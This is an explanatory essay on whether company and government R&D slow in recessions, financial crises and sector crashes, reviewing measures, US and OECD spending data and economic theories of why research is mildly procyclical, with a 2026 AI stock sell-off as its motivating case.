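# Whether research and innovation slow during recessions and financial crises, and what that implies for AI research after a crash

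## What it means for research to slow, and how economists measure it

Research and development (R&D) is the spending by which firms and governments try to create new knowledge, products and processes. Much of long-run economic growth depends on it. Economists have argued since at least the 1930s about whether slumps encourage innovation or hold it back by reducing funding and demand.

The first expectation is associated with Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian-born economist known for the idea of creative destruction, in which new firms and methods displace old ones. Barlevy (2005), in *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?*, gives the modern form of the claim. Production earns less in a recession, so a firm gives up less when it moves people and equipment from production to retooling the shop floor or trying out better products. Economists call what the firm gives up the opportunity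 cost of research. The same shift can happen between firms, when a start-up hires people whom an established company has laid off. If this is right, R&D should be countercyclical, rising in recessions and falling in booms.

Schumpeter's own claim was looser than the modern one. Dal Pont Legrand and Hagemann (2016), in *Business cycles, growth and economic policy*, quote a 1934 essay in which he called depressions "forms of something which has to be done, namely, adjustment to previous economic change". By adjustment he mainly meant the clearing out of weak firms and bad investments. He also held that speculation and loose banking could turn a normal recession into something much worse, and accepted that public spending could relieve the suffering. So evidence that companies cut R&D in recessions counts heavily against the modern claim, but less against what Schumpeter wrote about which firms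 survive.

The opposite view is that R&D is procyclical, meaning it rises in booms and falls in recessions. One argument for this is that research follows demand from customers. The economist Jacob Schmookler showed in 1966 that patenting in industries such as railways and paper-making followed earlier movements in those industries' investment and output. Griliches (1990), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, thought the statistical evidence weak by later standards but noted that nobody had overturned the conclusion. The other argument is that a firm pays for research years before the research earns anything, so it has to use its own profits or external finance (money from lenders or investors), and both tend to shrink in a slump.

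Both forces can work at once, and which one wins may depend on the kind of slump.

### Recessions, financial crises and sector crashes

A recession is a broad fall in economic activity that lasts months or more. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) sets the dates. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* requires the decline to be deep, wide and long enough, though an extreme result on one of these tests can make up for a weaker result on another. The committee dates one recession from March to November 2001 and the next from December 2007 to June 2009. A recession ends when the economy starts growing again, even if it has not regained its earlier level. Research budgets set in 2010 were therefore set during an official expansion, although US payroll employment did not pass its old peak until May 2014, almost five years after the recession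 ended.

A financial crisis is a breakdown in lending or banking that may cause or accompany a recession. *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) covers 1970 to 2025 and identifies crises by the presence of both significant signs of financial distress and substantial intervention by the authorities. Because this definition depends partly on what governments do, it may exclude a banking system that stays in distress without a rescue.

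A sector crash is a collapse of investment and share prices centred on one technology, such as the fall of internet and telecoms companies after 2000. Weakness in a single market does not amount to a recession, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* Whether research slows after a crash became a practical question in the autumn of 2026, when shares fell in the AI companies that pay for much of the world's AI research. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value in two months. US unemployment was only 4% that November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), so the fall in shares had not yet become a recession.

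These shocks overlap. Of 65 post-war recessions in a sample described by the San Francisco Fed (2016), 41 coincided with a bubble in shares or housing, and in 30 of those the bubble was in shares alone. The damage seems to depend on debt. *Leveraged Bubbles* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2015) studied 17 countries over 140 years and found deeper recessions and slower recoveries after bubbles fuelled by credit. According to Equitable Growth's summary, *Debt, equity, and differences among financial bubbles*, share bubbles without much borrowing did not make recessions detectably worse, but economies took an average of five years to recover fully from housing bubbles built on debt. The 2001 downturn was close to the first case and the 2008 downturn to the second. These findings are about the whole economy's output, which may barely change even when a technology loses its funding.

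There is more direct evidence that a finding about one shock need not hold for another. *Financial Crises and Innovation* (Hardy and Sever, 2020) compared industries in many countries by how much they rely on external finance. After banking crises, the more dependent industries cut patenting more than the others, and the gap lasted ten years or longer. The paper found no such gap after currency or government debt crises, or in recessions generally. The likely reason is that a banking crisis takes loans away even from firms whose customers are still buying, while an ordinary recession works more through sales. A sector crash, by contrast, shuts one field out of the share market and leaves other fields free to hire its engineers. The type of shock also affects how much a recession clears out weak firms. A 2017 article in LSE Business Review found that recessions still raise firms' average productivity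 when credit is tight, but by less after a financial shock.

### Measures of research, from inputs to outputs

Nobody can observe new knowledge directly, so economists count what goes into research and what comes out of it. Some of these counts aren't available until years later.

Of the measures of research, R&D spending responds fastest to a downturn. The US National Science Foundation compiles it yearly, and *Business cycles, R&D, and hysteresis* (Massari and Shadmani, 2025) uses quarterly figures from the national accounts that go back to 1949. The main flaw in this measure is the adjustment for inflation, because much of a research budget is salaries and a general price index may not track researchers' pay. If their pay stalls in a slump, a firm's inflation-adjusted spending can fall even though it does as much research as before. National totals are also a poor guide to small companies,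 because firms with at least 5,000 employees did 81% of the R&D that US private industry both financed and performed between 1957 and 1998, according to Barlevy.

Counting researchers avoids the price problem. Barlevy compared the number of full-time equivalent scientists and engineers with inflation-adjusted spending from 1954 to 2002 and found that the two moved closely together. This is good evidence that research actually shrinks when measured spending falls. But a headcount leaves out equipment and support staff, so it would not change if a laboratory kept its scientists but stopped buying them instruments.

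Patents are the most common measure of output. The delay between doing research and filing an application is short, because inventors tend to file early in a project. Hall, Griliches and Hausman (1983), in *Patents and R&D*, found that most of the effect of R&D on patenting comes in the first year or two. Pakes and Griliches (1980), in *Patents and R&D at the Firm Level*, also found a small effect that persisted for around five years.

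The delay between filing and grant is longer and much less regular. Griliches approximated it for the United States with a formula in which A is the number of applications in a given year and 65% of applications eventually succeed:

Grants in year t = 0.65 × (0.10 A(t−1) + 0.61 A(t−2) + 0.25 A(t−3) + 0.04 A(t−4))

Suppose applications drop by 10% for one year and then recover. Under this formula, grants fall by 1% in the following year, 6.1% in the second, 2.5% in the third and 0.4% in the fourth. The drop therefore shows up late in grant data, looks smaller than it was, and is spread over years when the economy may be growing again.

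That pattern holds when the Patent Office works at a steady pace, which it has not always done. US patent grants fell through most of the 1970s, though Griliches showed that applications had hardly declined. Many people took the fall in grants as a sign that inventors were running out of ideas, but the office had lost resources, and in 1979 it had no budget to print the patents it had approved. Careful studies therefore date a patent by its application date.

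Even with the right date, patent counts are an imprecise measure of research during recessions. Differences in R&D account for about 90% of the variation in patenting between firms, but only about 30% of the year-to-year variation within a firm, which is the kind that matters for studying recessions. Griliches's estimates from US data for 1954 to 1987 also imply that a 10% cut in company R&D went with a fall of only 2% to 4% in patent applications. A steady patent count during a recession is therefore weak evidence that research held up.

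Patents also vary greatly in value, and most are worth little. Economists can adjust for this by weighting each patent by how often later patents cite it. In a study of CT scanners that Griliches describes, weighted counts tracked the benefit to users, while plain counts tracked how much firms had spent. But citations take years to accumulate, so weighted counts undervalue patents from a recent crisis. Citations are also an imperfect sign of influence, because patent examiners add some of them to mark the limits of a claim.

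Weighting patents by quality can change how much research appears to slow in a crisis. Krzyzanowski and Walz, in *Bank regulation, lending and patenting*, studied firms whose banks had less to lend after European regulators raised capital requirements, and found that these firms produced fewer patents but of better quality. Hardy and Sever found that the number of patents and their total quality both fell after banking crises, while average quality did not appear to decline.

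Counts of new firms capture inventive work that never passes through a corporate research budget. In the United States, they are available only annually and from the late 1970s. Their main flaw is that most new firms sell something familiar. The few with something new may need years to bring it to market, so economists can infer little from a fall in start-ups today about when the missing products would have appeared.

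The last measure is productivity, which economists usually calculate as total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. It is the measure closest to what people hope research will deliver, but the least direct measure of research itself. It also moves for unrelated reasons, above all because machines stand idle in a slump, so Massari and Shadmani use a version that corrects for idle capacity. They estimate that when a shock pushes cyclical unemployment to one percentage point above its average, R&D growth stays below trend for nearly two years. Productivity then falls gradually until it is about 1.3% below its old path, and does not recover. This order fits the theory that lost research means lost knowledge, but the estimate cannot separate the effect of research from everything else a slump does to productivity. In the 1950s, Schmookler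 hoped to explain productivity with patent counts, but he found little correlation and ended up treating patents as a measure of inventive effort instead.

### Slowing without falling

R&D grows in most years, so one year's figure means little unless it is compared with what would otherwise have happened. Suppose that research spending normally grows 6% a year but grows only 2% in a bad year. Starting from 100, it reaches 102 instead of 106, so research has slowed even though spending rose. If growth then returns to 6%, spending in the second year is 108.1, still 3.8% below the trend of 112.4. Only a spell of growth above 6% would close the gap, and without one the downturn has prevented some research rather than just delayed it.

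Economists detrend data by removing the normal growth path, and the result depends on the path they choose. A bad year that looks like a sharp slowdown against a faster trend may barely look like one against a trend of 3%. The choice matters most after a boom. If economists fit the trend only to the late 1990s, it includes the dot-com boom, and ordinary research spending in 2002 looks like a collapse.

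### Finding the effect of one shock

Detrending shows that research slowed, but not why, because a banking crisis usually coincides with falling sales, falling share prices and widespread pessimism. The standard way to isolate one cause is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that suffered the shock with the change in a similar group that did not.

Two invented regions, East and West, go through the same recession, but only East's banks fail. Firms' research spending falls 15% in East, from $100 million to $85 million, and 5% in West, from $80 million to $76 million. The method compares percentage changes, so East's larger starting budget doesn't matter. It assumes that the recession would have cut East's spending by 5% even if its banks had survived. The remaining 10 percentage points are the estimated effect of losing the banks.

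This method assumes that East would have followed West if East's banks had survived. The assumption fails if the banks collapsed because East's main industry was already dying. It also fails if companies moved their laboratories from East to West, since the method then counts the same move twice, as a loss in one region and a gain in the other. Researchers check for the first problem by looking at whether the two regions followed similar trends in the years before the crisis.

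Most studies of real crises compare industries instead of regions. Peia's *Banking Crises and Investments in Innovation* (2017) does this with R&D spending around 13 banking crises, using industries that depend heavily on external finance as the exposed group. The think tank ITIF (2020) reports Hardy and Sever's estimate that patenting in finance-dependent industries fell by 9.3% more than in other industries over the four years after a banking crisis. This figure measures only the gap between the two groups, so it leaves out any effect the crisis had on both, like the 5% in the example. The total fall in patenting could be much larger than 9.3% or, if the other industries were growing, smaller.

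## How far company research spending falls in recessions

Comparisons between industries can show how much damage a banking crisis does, but measuring the overall fall in research spending requires national totals. Total US research spending has followed the business cycle fairly loosely since the Second World War. *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles* (Crouzet and Eberly, 2026) describes R&D as mildly procyclical, whereas spending on equipment and structures is among the most cyclical parts of the economy.

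### Research compared with other investment

Crouzet and Eberly removed the long-run trend from quarterly data on US private investment from 1950 to 2024 and compared the remaining fluctuations with those in output. The correlation with output was 0.73 for investment in equipment and structures and 0.45 for R&D. When they repeated the exercise with annual data, with non-financial corporations alone and with listed companies alone, the correlation for R&D ranged from 0.26 to 0.45, while that for equipment and structures never fell below 0.68.

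The main series probably includes other intangible investment, such as software, as well as R&D. It puts R&D at about 7% of the private sector's output today, but official surveys put all US research, including the government's, at only 3.4% of GDP. The extra investment doesn't seem to explain the result, because the correlation is also 0.44 among listed companies, whose accounts report R&D separately.

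Crouzet and Eberly also found that the ratio of R&D to output rose during the recessions of 1982, 1990, 2008 and 2020. This doesn't show that companies did more research in those years, because the ratio also rises when R&D falls by a smaller percentage than output. For example, if output drops 4%, from 100 to 96, and R&D drops 2%, from 5.0 to 4.9, the ratio rises from 5.0% to 5.1%.

Total US R&D fell by 1.1% after inflation in 2009, but GDP fell by 2.6%, so R&D rose from 2.74% of GDP in 2008 to 2.78%. These official figures are from *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2025), published by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, part of the US National Science Foundation. In the other three recessions on Crouzet and Eberly's list, the official figures show that business R&D grew.

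### The falls after 2000 and 2008, and the rise in 2020

The table gives NCSES's figures for R&D performed by US businesses, in billions of 2017 dollars.

| Year | R&D | Year | R&D | Year | R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 275.0 | 2007 | 311.8 | 2019 | 479.1 |
| 2001 | 271.7 | 2008 | 330.3 | 2020 | 515.6 |
| 2002 | 256.7 | 2009 | 318.9 | 2021 | 552.4 |
| 2003 | 260.7 | 2010 | 311.2 | | |
| 2004 | 263.4 | 2011 | 321.5 | | |

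Business R&D fell by 6.6% between 2000 and 2002 and did not pass its 2000 peak until 2005. It fell by 5.8% between 2008 and 2010 and did not pass its 2008 peak until 2013.

The fall after 2000 was slightly deeper, although the recession was much milder. US GDP grew by 1.0% in 2001 and 1.7% in 2002, so lost sales across the economy cannot explain much of the 6.6% cut in research. The collapse in internet and telecoms investment is the likelier cause. Crouzet and Eberly also do not list 2001 among the recessions in which the ratio of R&D to output rose. According to NCSES, business R&D fell from 1.95% of GDP in 2000 to 1.70% in 2004.

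NCSES introduced a new business survey in 2008, so some of the 5.9% jump in spending between 2007 and 2008 may come from the change of survey. That would make the peak look too high and the recovery too slow. Spending in 2010 was almost the same as in 2007.

Business R&D passed its old peak in 2013 but was still far below trend. Between 1980 and 2008 it had grown by an average of 4.0% a year after inflation, and at that pace it would have reached about $402 billion in 2013. The actual figure was $340 billion, or 15% less. Spending did not catch up with that path until 2021, and catching up did not replace the research that companies would have done in the 13 years between. The recovery may also have been weaker than these figures suggest, because NCSES has since found that companies were overstating their R&D in 2022 and earlier. Federal cuts contributed to the gap along with the crisis.

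In its science and technology outlook, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2012), a group of mostly rich countries, reported that its members' business R&D fell by 4.5% in 2009, the largest drop on record. Among the major spenders, only South Korea and France avoided a fall. Spending only partly recovered in 2010, and some countries where it grew again were still below their earlier level. In China, which is not a member and whose economy kept growing fast, business R&D rose by 26% in 2009.

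In the 2020 recession, US business R&D rose by 7.6% even though GDP fell by 2.2%, and it rose another 7.1% in 2021. The OECD found that total R&D across its member countries grew by 1.8% in 2020, down from 5% before the pandemic. This was the first global recession on record in which it did not fall. But the recession was unusual because the pandemic raised demand for vaccines and for the technology that let people work from home, and drug and digital companies already did a great deal of research. Research spending would probably change quite differently in a recession that hurt those industries.

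Company R&D, excluding research paid for by the federal government, fell in only four of the eleven US recessions between 1953 and 2020, according to NCSES's annual figures. The declines around 1970 and 1975 were both smaller than 3%, and spending grew by 6.6% in 1982, in the middle of a deep recession. The declines after 2000 and 2008 were the two worst on record, so studies of those periods probably overstate the effect of an ordinary recession. They may still be the right comparison for a large financial shock.

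### Which companies cut most

The best evidence suggests that companies differ widely in how much they cut research in recessions, even when the total falls only slightly. Benedetti-Fasil, Impullitti and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous Firms, Growth and the Long Shadows of Business Cycles*, studied listed US companies from 1987 to 2019. They split the companies into four groups by average profit over the period, relative to others in the same industry, and compared the growth of each group's R&D with the growth of its industry's output. R&D in the least profitable group rose and fell strongly with industry output, while R&D in the most profitable group hardly responded.

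Their explanation is that less productive companies are closer to going out of business, so when profits drop, they have less reason to pay for research they may not survive to benefit from. The test cannot confirm this on its own, because it sorts companies by profit instead of productivity. Unprofitable companies may also find it harder to borrow, and a shortage of credit would produce the same pattern.

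Benedetti-Fasil and colleagues probably understate the differences, because they included only companies with data for every year of the period. This leaves out any company that failed in 2001 or 2009 and any founded after 1987, so the companies most likely to have abandoned their research are missing.

These differences help explain why national totals are so steady, since the large companies that dominate them tend to have enough profit to keep funding research. Cuts at small or unprofitable companies barely show in the total, but they may still matter for growth. In Benedetti-Fasil and colleagues' model of the US economy, a shock that cuts GDP by 10% leaves it 4% below its old path twenty years later, and differences between companies account for about a quarter of that loss. This result comes from a simulation and depends on its assumptions about how research drives productivity.

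The size of the cuts also varies by industry. *Corporate R&D Spending Shrinks in 2009*, in the trade publication Instrument Business Outlook, summarised two surveys of the companies that spend most on research worldwide. Both found that R&D fell by less than revenue or capital expenditure (spending on long-lived equipment and buildings), and that a few industries, above all carmaking, made most of the cuts. In 2020, Renault cut its research by almost a quarter and the aircraft makers Boeing and Airbus cut theirs by nearly as much, while Tesla, whose sales were booming, raised its R&D by around 10%, according to Science|Business' *Research intensity up as COVID-19 infects corporate R&D spending*.

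In one version of the opportunity cost argument, companies that don't cut research in a recession pick up the work, or the people, that other companies drop. Crouzet and Eberly tested this on listed companies by separating changes in R&D within each company from shifts of R&D between companies. Most of the variation over the business cycle came from changes within companies, so there is little sign that rivals take over abandoned research during a recession. But listed companies account for only about 45% of private investment in the United States, and the test wouldn't detect an engineer leaving a listed company to join a start-up.

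### Whether governments make up the difference

Governments have reasons to spend more on research when companies spend less, but in a recession they also collect less tax and pay more in unemployment benefits. *Public R&D investment in economic crises* (Pellens, Peters and colleagues, 2024) examined which effect is stronger, using data from 29 OECD countries between 1995 and 2019. Over the business cycle as a whole, government-funded R&D was procyclical, with its growth about 0.4 percentage points lower when GDP growth was one point lower.

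That average comes mostly from good years. When GDP was shrinking, governments on average kept research funding about level, so they neither offset nor deepened the fall in company research. Only the countries in the top ten of a 2020 ranking of innovation performance increased their funding. In those countries, when GDP fell by 2%, government-funded R&D grew about one percentage point faster than it otherwise would have. Pellens and colleagues suggest that this widens the gap between strong and weak innovators. But the ranking dates from after the period they studied, so steady funding through earlier crises may have helped put those countries at the top.

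After the 2008 crisis, Germany expanded its research programmes, especially those for smaller companies, while Spain and Greece made severe cuts. Pellens and colleagues also found that government funding for company research did not vary with the business cycle. Most of the variation was in funding for universities and government laboratories.

Increases in federal funding offset a good part of the fall in company research in both of the worst US episodes. Between 2000 and 2002, the research that companies did without federal money fell by $16.4 billion in 2017 dollars. Federal funding for R&D rose by $12.0 billion over those years, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. Funding from other sources also rose, and total US R&D in 2002 was almost the same as in 2000. Between 2008 and 2010, companies' non-federal research fell by $15.9 billion and federal funding rose by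 $7.6 billion, about half as much.

Between 2000 and 2002, the extra federal money went to universities and federal laboratories, while federal funding for research in companies fell slightly. Total national research spending could therefore stay the same while shifting away from product development and towards academic and government science.

Government support also tends not to last. Across the OECD, government research budgets rose by about 9% in 2009, when many countries included research in their recovery packages, and then fell by about 4% in 2010. US federal funding peaked in 2009 and had fallen by 14% by 2014, to about its 2007 level. This is one reason business R&D took until 2013 to pass its old peak. Excluding federal money, it would have done so in 2012. Government budgets also rose and then fell after the pandemic began. OECD governments raised them by 15% in 2020, mainly for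 health, according to Science|Business' *Government R&D expenditure fell in 2021* (2022). The OECD (2023) later put the fall in 2021 at 3%. Government funding has therefore cushioned the first year or two of a crisis and then, at least after 2009, slowed the recovery.

### What "mildly procyclical" does and does not mean

Crouzet and Eberly's correlation is a good reason to expect a country's research spending to fall less in a recession than its spending on buildings and machinery. It also counts against the idea that companies as a whole do more research in recessions because it is cheaper then, which would make the correlation negative. Crouzet and Eberly think uncertainty itself may steady research spending, because a company can often find out whether a project will work only by continuing to pay for it.

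But a correlation measures how reliably two things move together, not how far they move. Benedetti-Fasil and colleagues estimate that US R&D is typically about 3% away from its trend, compared with 2% for GDP. By this measure, research is more volatile than the economy, though its swings often come at other times and for other reasons. Combining these figures with Crouzet and Eberly's correlations suggests that when GDP is 1% below its trend, R&D tends to be between 0.5% and 0.7% below its own. This is only a rough guide to the average, because the two papers cover different periods and the inputs are heavily rounded.

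The rule would have underestimated the fall in R&D in 2002. Even if GDP had been 2% below trend that year, the rule would have put R&D only 1% to 1.4% below trend, but R&D fell by 6.6% in absolute terms. For 2020, the rule would have predicted the wrong direction of change.

The correlation may also understate how far R&D falls in bad times, for two reasons. First, Crouzet and Eberly compare R&D with output in the same quarter or year, but companies often cut research late. Business R&D reached its lowest points in 2002 and 2010, after each recession had officially ended. Second, R&D may fall in good times as well as bad. Pellens and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Ouyang which found that company R&D falls when demand weakens, but also when demand is strong, presumably because companies then need their people for production. A correlation across both periods would be weak even if research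 dropped sharply in every recession.

Finally, the correlation describes all private research combined. If an industry that does 5% of a country's research halved its spending, the national total would fall by only 2.5%, and growth in other industries could easily offset that.

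## Why firms do not do more research when it is cheap

Companies should lose less output by moving staff to research in a recession, when there is less other work for them to do, yet total company research does not rise. Economists disagree about why. The reason matters for policy because easier lending would help firms that lack the money for research but do little for firms that have it and prefer to wait.

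### The opportunity cost argument

The argument for doing more research in a slump depends on three claims. First, research and production compete for the same people. R&D is mostly labour, and Barlevy reports that 40% of research wages go to support staff, who can probably switch to other work more easily than scientists can. Second, production earns less in a slump. Third, researchers are as likely to find something new in a slump as in a boom. Griliches's work supports this, because the number of patents from a given research effort does not seem to depend on the state of the economy.

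Suppose an engineer's production work is worth 100 a year to a firm in a boom and 60 in a slump, while the engineer's research would be worth 80 in either. Moving the engineer from production to research would lose the firm 20 a year in a boom but gain it 20 a year in a slump.

The answer changes if the value of research also moves with the economy. If research is worth 120 in a boom and 50 in a slump, while production is worth 100 and 60, the firm does better to do its research in the boom. Research still costs less in the slump, when the firm gives up 60 of production instead of 100, but its value has fallen by more than its cost. So in addition to the three claims, the argument needs the value of research to fall less in a slump than the value of production.

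### Firms with money also cut research

The simplest explanation is that firms want to do more research in recessions but can't pay for it. Barlevy (2004), in *On the Timing of Innovation in Stochastic Schumpeterian Growth Models*, tested this on listed US companies that seemed to have plenty of money. One group had at least $50 million in cash, in 1996 dollars, and the other had a net worth of at least $150 million, which they could borrow against. If a shortage of credit were the only obstacle, these companies should have done more research in recessions.

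Instead, these firms' average R&D growth fell in every recession, including the two in the early 1980s, when national R&D kept growing at its earlier rate. It also followed GDP more closely than R&D growth did in the sample as a whole.

Barlevy also points to several studies that found firms retrain workers, upgrade machines and reorganise mainly when demand is weak. These activities can cost as much as research, so a general shortage of credit should hold them back too. Firms do seem to time them for when the opportunity cost is low, which suggests that something particular to research stops firms from timing it the same way.

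The test on cash-rich companies gives every company equal weight, so it describes the typical company and not where most of the money went. Its dollar cutoffs also select large companies, which are not always the most profitable ones. When Benedetti-Fasil and colleagues sorted companies by profit, R&D at the most profitable ones hardly responded to their industry's output. The two results are hard to compare because they cover different periods and only Barlevy's is about recessions in the whole economy. Barlevy's evidence still shows that credit is not the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how large a part credit plays.

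### Rivals and the timing of an invention

Barlevy (2007), in *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development*, argues that firms avoid research in slumps because they expect to profit from an invention for only a short time. Rivals learn from a new product and from its patent, which has to describe the invention in detail. They then improve on the invention and take the inventor's customers. The inventor therefore depends most on the first few years of sales, which are worth much more in a boom.

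For example, suppose an invention earns $10 million a year in normal times but $4 million in a slump, and the slump will last two more years. If rivals will overtake the inventor after two years, launching now earns $8 million, 60% less than the $20 million it would earn in normal times. If the inventor can stay ahead for ten years, launching now earns $88 million instead of $100 million, only 12% less. If the slump also cuts the cost of an engineer's research by 40%, as in the earlier example, a firm with a ten-year lead should do the research now, while a firm with a two-year lead should wait until the slump ends.

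Society's interest is closer to that of the firm with the ten-year lead. An invention stays useful after a rival overtakes its owner, because the rival's better product builds on it. More research in slumps would therefore give society the same inventions with less lost production.

A firm could avoid the problem by doing the research in the slump and keeping the result until the boom. The economist Andrei Shleifer argued in 1986 that firms do hold back inventions in this way, and Patrick Francois and Huw Lloyd-Ellis later showed that research would then be countercyclical. Barlevy replies that firms don't seem to wait, since inventors usually apply for patents soon after a discovery. This is reasonable evidence about patented inventions, but much weaker evidence about those that firms keep secret.

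Slow research is a harder problem for the theory, because a firm whose project will take five years has little reason to care whether sales are weak today. Barlevy accepts that delays weaken the effect, but argues that the effect remains if good and bad times tend to last. In the numerical version of the model, a complete cycle takes ten years on average, so a typical slump lasts five years, whereas the US recession of 2001 lasted eight months. The theory therefore fits long slumps, or products that firms can develop quickly, better than it fits developing a new drug during a short recession.

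The theory also holds only if profits fall by more than the cost of research. In the simplest version of Barlevy's model they don't, and research is countercyclical. Adding fixed costs, which a firm pays however much it sells, reverses the result. Take a firm with sales of 100, variable costs of 80 and fixed costs of 10, which makes a profit of 10. If sales and variable costs both fall by 10%, its profit falls by 20%, to 8. In Barlevy's calculations, research becomes procyclical once fixed costs exceed about 8.6% of output. Barlevy set them at 8.8%, but US data on staff outside production suggest a figure nearer 13%.

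Barlevy estimates that economic fluctuations reduce households' lifetime consumption by about 0.36% in this model, and that badly timed research accounts for two-thirds of the loss. This is small, but Barlevy thinks it is probably too low because long-run growth varies much less in the model than in reality. One possible remedy is to subsidise research during recessions, but Barlevy warns that firms might take the money and put little effort into the research, and that officials would struggle to tell because good research often fails too.

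### A test of the theory, and a correction

If Barlevy is right, research should be most procyclical in industries where new products quickly become obsolete and where patents give little protection from imitators. Fabrizio and Tsolmon (2014) were the first to test this, in *An Empirical Examination of the Procyclicality of R&D Investment and Innovation*. They combined data on listed US companies from 1975 to 2002 with data on the output of each company's industry. They also used a 1994 survey that asked companies how fast new products and processes appeared in their industry and how often patents protected an innovation effectively.

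Fabrizio and Tsolmon found that R&D spending was more procyclical in industries with faster obsolescence. They measured innovation separately and found that it was more procyclical where patent protection was weaker. Both results fit Barlevy's theory.

Five years later, van Ophem, van Giersbergen and colleagues (2019) replicated the work on R&D spending in *The cyclicality of R&D investment revisited*, published in the Journal of Applied Econometrics. They found that the original data recorded missing R&D figures as zero. A company that spent $10 million every year but failed to report it once would appear to have spent nothing that year. Zeros made up 38% of the 71,264 observations, each covering one company in one year. Removing the false zeros left 40,922 observations.

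They also objected to the original equation, which let each industry's R&D follow its own long-run trend, depending on the industry's obsolescence, patent protection and use of external finance. Fabrizio and Tsolmon had given no reason for these trends. The replication therefore included versions without the trends, which compare each company's R&D with its own average over the years.

The table shows some of the replication's estimates. The output column gives the average percentage change in R&D that goes with a 1% change in output. The last three columns show how much larger that response is when an industry scores one unit higher on the characteristic. An asterisk marks the estimates in those columns that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

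| Version | Observations | Output | Obsolescence | Patent protection | External finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data and equation | 71,264 | 0.16 | 0.341* | −0.178 | 0.039 |
| Corrected data, original equation | 40,922 | 0.09 | 0.091 | −0.313 | 0.044 |
| Corrected data, no industry trends | 45,061 | 0.14 | −0.005 | 0.066 | 0.105* |
| The same, with each company's own output | 52,891 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.048 | −0.021* |

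R&D is procyclical on average in all four versions, and for at least 85% of the observations in each. The replication also supports Barlevy's finding that R&D growth rises with industry output. When the data included the false zeros, that link disappeared once van Ophem and colleagues allowed for differences in companies' finances. In the corrected data, 10% faster output growth went with about 1% faster R&D growth, a much weaker response than Barlevy's original estimates of about 2% to 9%.

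The obsolescence result did not hold up in the replication. Correcting the data alone cut the estimate by almost three-quarters, and without the industry trends it was close to zero. Patent protection had no clear effect on the cyclicality of R&D spending in any of these versions, including the one with the original data. Fabrizio and Tsolmon's patent result was about innovation, which the replication did not re-examine, so it still partly supports Barlevy.

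Van Ophem and colleagues concluded that external finance was the one characteristic that still mattered, but this is fragile evidence for the credit explanation. Research in industries that rely on outside money followed the industry's output more closely than research elsewhere, but it followed the company's own output less closely. This may be because companies funded by investors, such as young drug developers, don't pay for research out of sales. Two further versions of the analysis, which used industry output and allowed each company its own trend, found no clear effect of external finance.

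### What keeps research steady

Rivalry and credit may explain why research falls in slumps, but not why it usually falls much less than spending on buildings and machinery. The main explanations for this are that research teams are expensive to rebuild and that firms can gain some information only by doing research.

Bloom (2007), in *Uncertainty and the Dynamics of R&D*, starts from the cost of hiring and firing scientists. Suppose a firm loses 20 a year by keeping a researcher through a slump, while dismissing that researcher and later training a replacement costs 50. Dismissal saves money only if the slump lasts longer than two and a half years, so a firm that doesn't know how long it will last has good reason to wait before deciding.

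In Bloom's simulations, these costs lead firms to leave their research budgets unchanged across a range of business conditions. The range widens as uncertainty grows, and Bloom reports that uncertainty rises by 50% to 100% in recessions. Firms then make smaller cuts to research, but also smaller increases. Research spending should therefore fall late and recover slowly, as US business R&D did in the downturns of 2001 and 2008.

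Research budgets are persistent. Among US manufacturers in the 1990s, Bloom found a correlation of 0.69 between a company's rate of R&D and its rate two years earlier. The correlation was 0.27 for investment and below 0.1 for growth in sales or employment. But long projects would produce the same pattern even if hiring and firing cost nothing. When Bloom wrote, nobody had directly estimated these costs for research, and their form affects the result. Uncertainty has almost no effect in the simulations if small changes to a budget cost almost nothing and only large, rapid ones are expensive.

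Steady budgets may also make research more productive. According to the Smith School of Business' *Innovation in Dangerous Times*, persistent spending can raise the quantity of research output by 5% to 10% and its quality by up to 30%. Some of this association may arise because firms whose research is going well have more reason to keep paying for it.

Crouzet and Eberly propose another reason research spending stays steady, one that doesn't depend on the cost of changing the budget. A firm considering a new factory can wait to find out whether steel and wages get cheaper, but a firm with a possible new drug has to run trials to find out whether it works.

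Being able to stop partway makes it worth starting some projects that look like losing money. Suppose a finished project would be worth 10. A pilot study costs 1 and shows whether the remaining work will cost 6 or 14, which are equally likely. The expected total cost is 11, so the project seems to lose 1. But the firm can stop if the remaining work will cost 14. Half the time it continues and gains 4, and half the time it stops and gains nothing, so it gains 2 on average, or 1 after paying for the pilot study.

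Crouzet and Eberly use a model from the economist Robert Pindyck in which a firm learns about costs continuously. For a pure research project, the expected remaining cost C changes according to:

dC = −I dt + σ√(IC) dz

Here I is the rate of spending, dt is a short period of time, dz is a random shock that averages zero, and σ (sigma) measures the typical size of surprises about cost. Spending brings the project closer to completion and produces good or bad news about its cost. If the firm stops spending, I is zero and the expected cost doesn't change, so the firm gains nothing by waiting.

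In the special case where the firm also doesn't mind how long it waits for its money (an interest rate of zero), the solution is simple:

C* = (1 + σ²/2)V

V is the value of the finished project, and C* is the highest expected cost at which the firm will still go ahead. With V = 10 and no uncertainty, C* is 10. When σ, which measures uncertainty, is 0.4, σ²/2 is 0.08 and C* is 8% higher, at 10.8. Greater uncertainty makes the firm willing to take on more expensive projects because it gains if a project turns out cheaper than expected and can abandon the project if it turns out more expensive. For a factory whose costs depend only on outside prices, greater uncertainty lowers C* and the firm waits.

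The effect is modest compared with the other effects of a slump. If uncertainty rose by half, taking σ from 0.4 to 0.6, C* would rise from 10.8 to 11.8. A fall of about 8.5% in V would cancel that increase. It is also unclear whether recessions make research itself more uncertain. Bloom cites increases in the volatility of share prices, bond prices and industrial production, but a recession doesn't obviously make it harder to predict whether a molecule will work. The pandemic did create new technical questions, which may be why this explanation fits 2020 best. Crouzet and Eberly show that their mechanism could make research less cyclical than other investment, but they don't test whether it does.

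### Which explanations the evidence can separate

The evidence is strong enough to conclude that firms do not usually time formal R&D for periods when its opportunity cost is low, and that a shortage of credit is not the only reason research falls in downturns.

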